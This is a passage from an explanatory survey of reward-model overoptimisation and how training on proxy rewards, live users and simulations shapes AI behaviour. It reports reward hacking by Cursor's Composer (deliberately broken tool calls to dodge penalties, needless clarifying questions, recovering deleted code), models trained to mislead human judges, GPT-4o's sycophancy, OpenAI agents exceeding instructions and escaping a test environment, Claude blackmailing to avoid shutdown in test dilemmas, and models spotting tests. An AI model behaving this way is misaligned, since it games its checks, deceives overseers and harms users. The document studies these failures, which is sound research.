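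The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero. This happens at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the curve's height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 replies.

| Replies ($n$) | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
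| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, ten replies give 72% of the highest possible gain, so stopping well before the peak sacrifices little. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. Beyond either peak there is a value inversion, in which the proxy ranks later policies above earlier ones with higher gold scores.

If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of true quality, it would overestimate the replies it scores highest, but the gold score wouldn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer replies were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer replies higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

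As KL divergence increased, reinforcement learning both improved and overoptimised more slowly than best-of-$n$, so the divergence isn't a fair measure for comparing the two. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculated the highest reward that any method could reach at each level of divergence. Best-of-$n$ came close to this limit, while three common training methods fell well short, so some of the divergence training introduces doesn't increase the reward. But best-of-$n$ has to generate $n$ replies for every question.

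### What delays the decline

The coefficient $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxies got larger. In the worked example, halving $\beta$ would double the height of the peak and move it to a KL divergence of 25. Reaching that peak with best-of-$n$ would take about 200 billion replies to each prompt, far more than anyone would generate.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

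Gao and colleagues tried two sizes of policy. The larger one started with better replies and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. It is somewhat surprising that the more capable policy didn't exploit the proxy faster, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither policy was capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

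For a given amount of drift, training with the KL penalty reached a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold score. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did. Gao and colleagues caution that these results may depend on their training settings.

The size of the penalty still matters, because the best policy for the penalised objective multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. If the reward model scores a reply one point too high, the error makes that reply 2.7 times as likely relative to other replies when $\lambda=1$, and 22,000 times as likely when $\lambda=0.1$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from using a proxy can grow exponentially with both the size of the error and $1/\lambda$.

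### When the standard is another model

These experiments used a second reward model, the gold model, in place of human judgement, and it could also be wrong. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten replies according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The experiment was designed to measure this kind of error. But the best of 30,000 described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability", and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the right answer.

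The gold reward model and the proxies were also built from the same family of language models, so they may share errors that people wouldn't make. If so, a proxy's scores could diverge from human judgement sooner than they diverge from the gold scores. The gold labels were also perfectly consistent, whereas people disagree. When Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with other reward models and reversed a quarter of the labels, they saw the same rise and fall.

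Questions with known answers can replace the gold reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model write up to 512 replies to each school maths problem and used a reward model to choose one. The share of correct choices peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 replies. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, far from what the reward model handled well, the share fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. So the decline isn't just an effect of using one reward model to judge another. However, this experiment tested only selection, not training.

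### How far a set of comparisons goes

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for how much a given number of comparisons allows a policy to improve. Suppose the true rewards of different replies are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. There are $M$ comparisons, the policy may drift by a KL divergence of at most $K$, and a share $p$ of all replies suits any given prompt. The average gain in true reward is then at most

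$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different replies. Even someone who knew the exact reward of each of those replies could do no better than pick the best suitable one. The limit contains a square root and a logarithm because the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution averages at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean.

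Once $K$ exceeds the second limit, further drift can't raise the ceiling, and with an imperfect reward model it may lower the result. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the permitted divergence in step with $\log M$. Under this rule, 500 times as much data allows only about 6 more units of divergence.

More data also helps only modestly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%. Doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

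To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They fitted the proxies to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with best-of-$n$ selection from up to 8,192 replies. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in results, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. When the labels were noisy, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted best. Returns diminish steeply under either formula.

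The formula is less useful for setting a limit on training. Nobody knows $p$ for a real set of prompts, and the theory assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about replies they don't include, whereas a reward model is meant to generalise to new replies. In the experiment, the number of prompts also rose with the number of comparisons, from two to 1,000, so part of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

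### Fresh labels on the current policy's replies

A reward model fitted to old replies goes out of date as the policy changes. Developers can collect human comparisons of the current policy's replies, refit the reward model and continue training. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), this procedure is effective but expensive and slow. Plant engineers similarly measure slopes at the current settings, and Janner and colleagues kept collecting data with the current policy.

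Gao and colleagues extended their curve to predict its value. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

This is equivalent to adding $k$ separate runs of length $d/k$, so the maximum gain is $k$ times that of a single run. Gao and colleagues warn that this can't continue indefinitely and assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round.

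Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at similar divergence. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

Fitting each reward model to the labels from all rounds worked best. This also gave the models more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of fresh labels. However, reward models fitted only to the latest labels, with no more data than in the first round, still prevented the collapse.

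Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy, as the formula assumes, a policy that had already overoptimised often couldn't recover even with a new reward model. Fresh labels therefore work better if developers discard the policy that exploited the old reward model.

### Several reward models, or a cautious one

New labels cost money, but developers can fit several reward models to the labels they already have. If the reward models disagree about a reply, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose five reward models score one reply 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, and all score another 0.8. The first reply has the higher average, 1.0, but a pessimistic rule that uses the lowest score would choose the second. So would one that subtracts half the variance from the average, because it gives the first reply −1 and the second 0.8.

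*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that these rules are versions of a single formula, $-\tau\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\tau}]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible rewards $r$. The formula gives the ordinary average reward when $\tau$ is very large and the lowest possible reward as $\tau$ approaches zero. In between, it gives roughly the average minus $1/(2\tau)$ times the variance.

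Coste and colleagues tested such rules with five reward models that differed only in the random numbers used in fitting them. With either pessimistic rule, best-of-$n$ selection showed no decline in gold score up to 12,500 replies, even with a quarter of the labels reversed. Ordinary averaging still led to a decline when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the gold score.

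The results were less encouraging when Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data. Using five reward models worked better than using one, especially if each was built on a separately pretrained language model, but all five could make the same mistake. Policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers, and summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality.

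Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as developers add reward models with unbiased errors, the result approaches what the true reward would give, but errors shared by all the models remain. For example, if every reward model overrates long answers, none of the rules can correct it.

A single reward model's scores can also be adjusted to penalise unusual replies. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary replies. The network's prediction error is larger on unusual replies, so they subtracted that error from the reward. With 512 replies to each school maths problem, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%.

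Ignoring the reward and picking the most ordinary reply did almost as well, at 80.3%. On the harder reasoning tasks it did much better than the combination, with 22.1% against 11.0%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding strange replies rather than from using the reward model better. Picking the most ordinary reply works when the language model's typical answer is good, but it would tend to reject a reply that is unusual because it is better.

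### Rewards from proofs and tests

In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer without predicting anyone's opinion. Developers call rewards based on these checks verifiable rewards, but the checks differ greatly in how much they verify.

A proof checker examines every step of a formal proof, so a reward for passing it measures almost exactly whether the proof is valid. The remaining risks are a formal statement that doesn't express the intended theorem, a bug in the checker, and an unproved assumption added to the proof.

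A software test suite runs a program on selected inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Suppose a function must decide whether a year is a leap year, and the tests try 2023, 2024 and 2025. A function that checks only whether the year is divisible by four passes all three tests but gives the wrong answer for 2100. More tests would catch this error, but no finite list would catch every possible error. Most tests also don't check how the program reached its result, whether the code is readable or how the author came to write it.

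Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the training of Composer 2.5, a language model for programming. For some training tasks, an agent removed a feature from working software, and Composer had to write it again. The reward depended on whether the software's tests passed.

In one task, Composer found a leftover cache from a type-checking tool, worked out its format and recovered the signature (the inputs and output) of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct an interface written by someone else. Cursor used AI agents that monitor training to find these cases, but doesn't report how often they occurred.

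The recovered code may have been correct and the test results accurate, but the reward failed to measure what the task was supposed to teach, which was how to write the feature. A proof checker has the same weakness. If a language model finds an existing proof in a file and copies it, the proof is still valid, but the reward encourages searching for files.

Cursor has measured a similar problem on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs that programmers have since fixed. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had a separate AI agent read the records of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The agent judged that 63% of Opus's successes came from finding the known fix. When Jain removed the project's history and restricted internet access, the share of bugs Opus solved fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's share fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

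If the audit is right, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus's 87 percentage points, yet its score fell by only 14 points. Opus could apparently solve most of those bugs without looking up the answer. The tests scored a retrieved fix the same as one Opus worked out itself, so they couldn't distinguish between the two skills.

### Approval and correctness

A person's approval is close to the real outcome when they ask for a birthday poem, because they probably want one they like. It is a less reliable measure when they ask whether a program works, because they want a correct answer but may approve of a wrong one.

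In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both approval and correctness with human judges. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's preferences in general chat and the other to judgements of similar answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Judges had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

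| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. After the language models were trained with the second reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests and were harder to read.

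These policies trained against automatic rewards that shared the judges' weaknesses, so fresh labels from equally rushed people would not have fixed the problem. Giving the labellers more time might have, since the correct answers came from groups of people with no time limit. The language models were small and dated from 2023 or earlier, and a more capable one might improve more in correctness from the same training.

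People may also approve of a reply because it agrees with them or flatters them, which researchers call sycophancy. Human preferences are a common explanation for sycophancy in language models, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of it was present before preference training. The researchers tested three families of open language models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Scores before preference training were at least 92% of the scores after it. Preference training raised the scores in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

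All three families used methods that train the policy directly on pairs of replies, without a separate reward model, so the study doesn't show what happens when a policy optimises hard against one. Verifiable rewards did not prevent sycophancy. In one family, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a later stage that used them.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines the human choices themselves. Across three datasets, the replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree depends on the subject and on whether the user is right. For personal advice, the paper cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which people could prefer and trust sycophantic replies, so collecting more labels from those people would reinforce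 sycophancy.

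## AI products trained on live users and systems

When people use a product for their own work, their reactions can reveal problems that paid raters would miss, because raters judge answers to questions that someone else asked. A company that turns these reactions into a reward can train on real users instead of simulating them. The reward is still a proxy, though, and mistakes made during training affect customers.

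### A new version every five hours

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor does this with Composer. One cycle works like this:

1. Cursor releases a checkpoint, which is a saved version of Composer, to people using its editor.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond. Cursor converts billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions into rewards.
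3. Training adjusts all of Composer's weights according to the rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version that Cursor is training. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make it easier to optimise a behaviour past the point where it helps. User reactions are also noisy, so each update needs a lot of them. Evolutionary Operation has the same problem in factories, where justifying one change can take weeks of production, but Cursor has enough users to collect the data in hours.

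Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, randomly assigning users to one of two versions and comparing the results. Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest. For example, if 70% of edits had stayed in the code before, a relative rise of 2.28% would make that 71.6%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margins of error, or say whether the percentages are relative.

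The test also can't show that live training works better than simulation, because it compared Composer before and after live training, with no third version given the same amount of extra training in simulation. Cursor could find out by training two copies of one checkpoint with equal computing power, one on live users and the other in simulated sessions, and then giving both to users.

Most training still happens in simulation. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer's large-scale reinforcement learning takes place in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions as closely as possible. The report gives a reason to distrust less careful imitations. In tasks from Cursor's own engineers' work, the typical request is 390 characters long and leads to changes in 181 lines of code. In the public benchmarks the team examined, typical requests are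 three to eight times as long, and two of those benchmarks typically need only 7 to 10 changed lines. The team found that scores on public benchmarks often track real usefulness only loosely.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid receiving a negative reward.

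Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt earns −0.4 on average. A broken call was discarded, which left the policy unchanged, as a reward of zero would, so it was the better choice. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered this behaviour.

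In the other reward hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, which is why *CollabLLM* trained an assistant to ask more of them. But Cursor's reward didn't penalise asking too many, and Jackson and colleagues say that without a correction, Composer's editing rate drops steeply. They caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, though they don't describe the change.

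### What users notice and what the company records

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with. In simulation, a policy that cheats gets a higher score. With real users, each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report", because users are trying to get something done and will object.

This is true only if users notice the harm and the company's measurements record it. Users will probably notice when a broken tool call makes their task fail, but Cursor was discarding those examples. Needless questions may also have annoyed users, yet the reward kept favouring them until Cursor's staff intervened.

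Users don't notice every harm. Suppose an update raises the share of edits with a hidden security flaw from 1% to 2%. Users would keep most of these edits because the code appears to work, so the share of edits kept would hardly change. The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiments missed faults in much the same way.

Cheating can be caught in simulation too. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, the Cursor team watched for unexpected behaviour and found that the model had started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and none of its other tools. The team added further rewards to correct such habits when necessary. Whether users are real or simulated, finding a reward hack requires measuring something that the reward doesn't already include.

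### A ChatGPT update that passed its A/B test

Users can also like a change that is bad for them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

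The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a reply. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. That fits Yang and colleagues' finding that most sycophancy is present before preference training, since user feedback would then only have to weaken what was suppressing it. But the update also changed how ChatGPT handled memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's account doesn't compare versions trained with and without the thumbs reward, so it's unclear how much that reward contributed.

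The update had generally done well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of the offline tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

The experts' impression was a better guide than the A/B test with real users. OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product, so the test measured much the same thing as the new reward and was likely to share its errors. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI also wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

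After two days of monitoring the full release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it collects feedback. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B test results look good.

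### How often expected improvements fail

Experts are often wrong about what users will respond to, as the records of A/B tests at large companies show. This counts against trusting experts over users, which the GPT-4o case might suggest companies should do.

*Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes a contest to guess which of six versions of a house-search box would do best on one of Microsoft's websites. Twenty-one people at the company that designed the box took part. Three guessed right, where random guessing would have produced three or four correct answers. The winning version raised referral revenue by almost 10%.

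Microsoft's advertising team wanted to add three offers to the MSN home page and expected them to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. Kohavi and colleagues showed the new page to 5% of US visitors for 12 days. Clicks and page views each fell by 0.35%. The lost clicks were worth more than the expected income from the offers, so Microsoft dropped the idea.

Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested helped, a third made no significant difference and a third did harm. Releasing every idea its teams believed in would therefore have made things worse about as often as better. Ideas succeed less often on products that companies have already optimised heavily, as Bing (2013) found with its search engine. GrowthBook's *Designing AB Testing Experiments for Long Term Growth* lists success rates from several companies, and AB Tasty's *1000 Experiments Club*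 gives one for Kohavi's later work on search at Airbnb.

| Company | Share of tested ideas that helped |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% |
| Bing | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% each |
| Airbnb search | 8% (20 of 250) |

GrowthBook and AB Tasty sell A/B testing software, so they benefit from the message that intuition is unreliable. The figures also leave out ideas that teams rejected before testing, which may have been worse. GrowthBook says Microsoft's 33% followed a lot of work refining ideas before any test. Some ideas that made no significant difference may have had effects too small for the test to detect.

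Even so, the few successes can be worth a lot. The 20 successful ideas at Airbnb together raised the rate at which visitors booked by 6%.

When success is rare, many apparent successes are false. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 help and 900 have no effect. A typical test detects a real improvement 80% of the time, so 80 of the 100 pass. About 2.5% of the other 900 will look like significant improvements by chance, which adds 22 or 23 false successes. About 22% of the ideas that pass therefore have no effect, which matches the risk GrowthBook gives for companies with a 10% success rate. At a success rate of 33%, the risk is about 6%. Repeating a test before release would catch most of these errors.

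### Using simulated shoppers to choose what to test

Newer data shows a higher success rate. *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026) examined 318 website tests that had run for more than three weeks. The new design won 137 tests (43%) and lost 113, and the other 68 were inconclusive. The tests came from partners of one company, Squoosh AI, which chose them from a larger collection, so they don't show how often new designs win in general.

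The study tested whether simulated users could predict the results. Squoosh fine-tuned a language model on records of people browsing websites, then had it act as 1,000 shoppers on each version of a page. It predicted 84% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 62% for the best general-purpose language model in the study and 43% for always predicting that the new design would win. Of the 126 new designs it favoured, 118 had won their real tests, and it missed another 19 winners.

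A team with weaker ideas would find these predictions less reliable. Suppose only 10% of its new designs would win and the rest were split equally between losses and inconclusive results. If the simulated shoppers made errors at the same rates as in the study, about 67% of the designs they favoured would win, compared with 94% in the study. Those designs would still be a useful shortlist for real tests. However, Squoosh was evaluating its own product, and it doesn't know how many of the websites also appeared in the model's training data.

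### What real trials cost the people in them

Showing extra adverts to 5% of visitors for 12 days does little harm, and a company can easily stop. Other trials carry more serious risks, which a small trial may not reveal. Suppose an update would seriously harm one user in 100,000. A test with 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including anyone the update would harm, while a release to 500 million people would harm about 5,000.

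People in an A/B test often don't know they are in one. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce such updates, and it planned to test some of them on volunteers first. Volunteers can give proper consent, but they may not be typical users. Someone who turns to ChatGPT for reassurance during a crisis is probably less likely to sign up for a trial, and may be especially vulnerable to sycophancy.

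Some outcomes also take a long time to appear. Kohavi and colleagues tested whether viewers would return to a video site more often if adverts came after the first video instead of before it. They spent two weeks identifying a group of users and then followed them for six weeks. The return rate rose by just over 2%, which didn't make up for showing less than half as many adverts. In six weeks, Cursor could release about 200 versions of Composer, so a result that takes this long can't guide each update.

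Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents work alone for several hours at a time. Feedback will then come less often, but it should be more informative because users will judge finished work.

A company can withdraw a bad version of a product, but it can't reverse all of its effects. When OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, it couldn't undo decisions people had already made on the sycophantic version's advice. Agents that act on the internet can also cause lasting harm to people who never chose to use them.

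### Training without the live internet

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reported that OpenAI suspended some of its training as a result.

More incidents came to light in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites over the summer. In one case, they took freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The agents didn't appear to have disclosed anything confidential, but OpenAI considered the incidents serious enough to warn the agencies.

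On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access because of a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October with additional safeguards. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (KSL, 2026) reported that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These organisations learned of it only afterwards, so they had no chance to refuse.

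OpenAI now bars live internet access when it trains its most advanced models. The models use a stored version of the web instead, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping models in sandboxes during research. Composer does act on real computers, but only after Cursor has tested each checkpoint, and it works for a user who oversees it.

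A stored copy of the web is a model of the environment. It can be accurate for reading the pages it contains, but it goes out of date, and by itself it can't show how a website's owner would respond to a message or an order. These limits may not matter much for some skills, since the Qwen team's agent learned more about searching from fictional worlds than from a live search engine. They probably matter more when an agent has to learn from the effects of its own actions on a live service. OpenAI made the change for safety because it judged current security and alignment research too weak for live training. Kitson reports that the restriction will stay until OpenAI has developed stronger security measures.

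## How systems trained in simulation behave outside it

A language model that learns to search a stored copy of the web will later search the live web, and a robot trained in a simulator will have to walk on a real floor. Training can't reward what the system does in the new setting, and it may behave wrongly there, which researchers call misgeneralisation. When this happens, the system may have lost a skill, learned the wrong goal or responded to signs that it was in a test.

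Suppose a robot learns in a simulated warehouse to carry parcels to a red door, which is always at the north end. In the real warehouse, the red door is on the east side. The robot has lost a skill if it skids into a shelf because the simulated floor had more grip. If it walks smoothly to the north end and puts the parcel down there, it has kept the skill but learned the wrong goal. It might also find the door every time but throw the parcels, because it learned to be gentle only under the simulator's flat lighting.

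Moving the door inside the simulator would reveal the wrong goal without any real trials, because the floor and lighting stay the same. Changing only the lighting, with the task kept the same, can test whether the robot recognises the simulator. A robot that has lost a skill may also react to the lighting, as the Breakout agent failed when a camera replaced exact images. That robot becomes clumsy, while one that recognises the simulator stays competent but behaves differently.

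### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed experimentally that an agent can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal. One experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't rely on memorising a few of them.

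During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, but in the test it could be anywhere within reach. The agent still got past the monsters to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin on the way. The reward was correct and the agent scored badly on it, so this wasn't reward hacking.

During training, running right earned as much as looking for the coin, so the reward favoured neither. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If an agent that only runs right misses half of those coins, it loses 1% of the possible reward, or an average of 0.1 points per level. The reward then favours an agent that looks for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for an agent to find them anywhere in the test levels.

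Other tasks need more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it went to that corner even after they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in larger and larger regions around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Several wrong goals can fit the same training. The CoinRun agent might have learned to run right or to reach the wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall each of the 114 times it got there. Yet its critic, the network that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so the critic and the network that chooses actions had learned different wrong goals.

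Changing the relative numbers of objects in an environment can also reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In another maze, an agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. The screen showed how many keys it had, but during training it rarely, if ever, had a reason to stop collecting them.

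### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to calculate whether an agent is still pursuing some goal. Let $\tau$ be the path the agent takes. One hypothesis is that it pursues some reward $R$, and the other is that it follows some arbitrary rule $d$ for choosing actions. The probability of the path under each is

$$p_{\text{goal}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{rule}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

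where $\eta$ gives the prior probability of each reward or rule. If the path is more likely under the first hypothesis but earns little reward, the agent has probably learned the wrong goal.

In a test in a small grid world, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that a policy was pursuing a goal when the policy walked efficiently to where the goal used to be. It gave 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck after starting from a new square. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and sensible priors are hard to choose. For a language model, researchers usually have to change the situation and see what the model does.

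### Training on the test or on the reasons

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published a study in which language models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude did this and what kind of training would stop it.

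Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of chats without tools, whereas in the dilemmas it acted on its own with tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the safety training did not cover such situations, so Claude fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one of the tests, it misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. As in CoinRun, the skills carried over without the intended behaviour. But Claude may have been continuing a familiar kind of story rather than pursuing a stable goal of its own.

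In one experiment, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had received different further training faced three dilemmas, which offered opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Training text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with harmless responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that discuss ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
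| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The copy of Claude trained on advice did best in the audits overall, even though its training data had a person, rather than Claude, facing the dilemma.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate on the test was near zero. In situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on similar dilemmas therefore made the test less useful, because a low score no longer showed that Claude would behave well elsewhere.

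The advice worked well only when Claude revised its draft replies to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

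Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over further than others, but they did not find that any kind carries over everywhere. They worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized language models, and they acknowledge that Claude might still act harmfully in situations their tests don't cover.

### Signs of a test

Training can also teach a language model to behave differently when it detects a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2 at Cursor, said that a model can sometimes work out that its environment is fake, and then tries tricks that earn more reward there. This is one reason Cursor makes its training environments as much like users' computers as possible. Cassano gave no figures for how often models do this.

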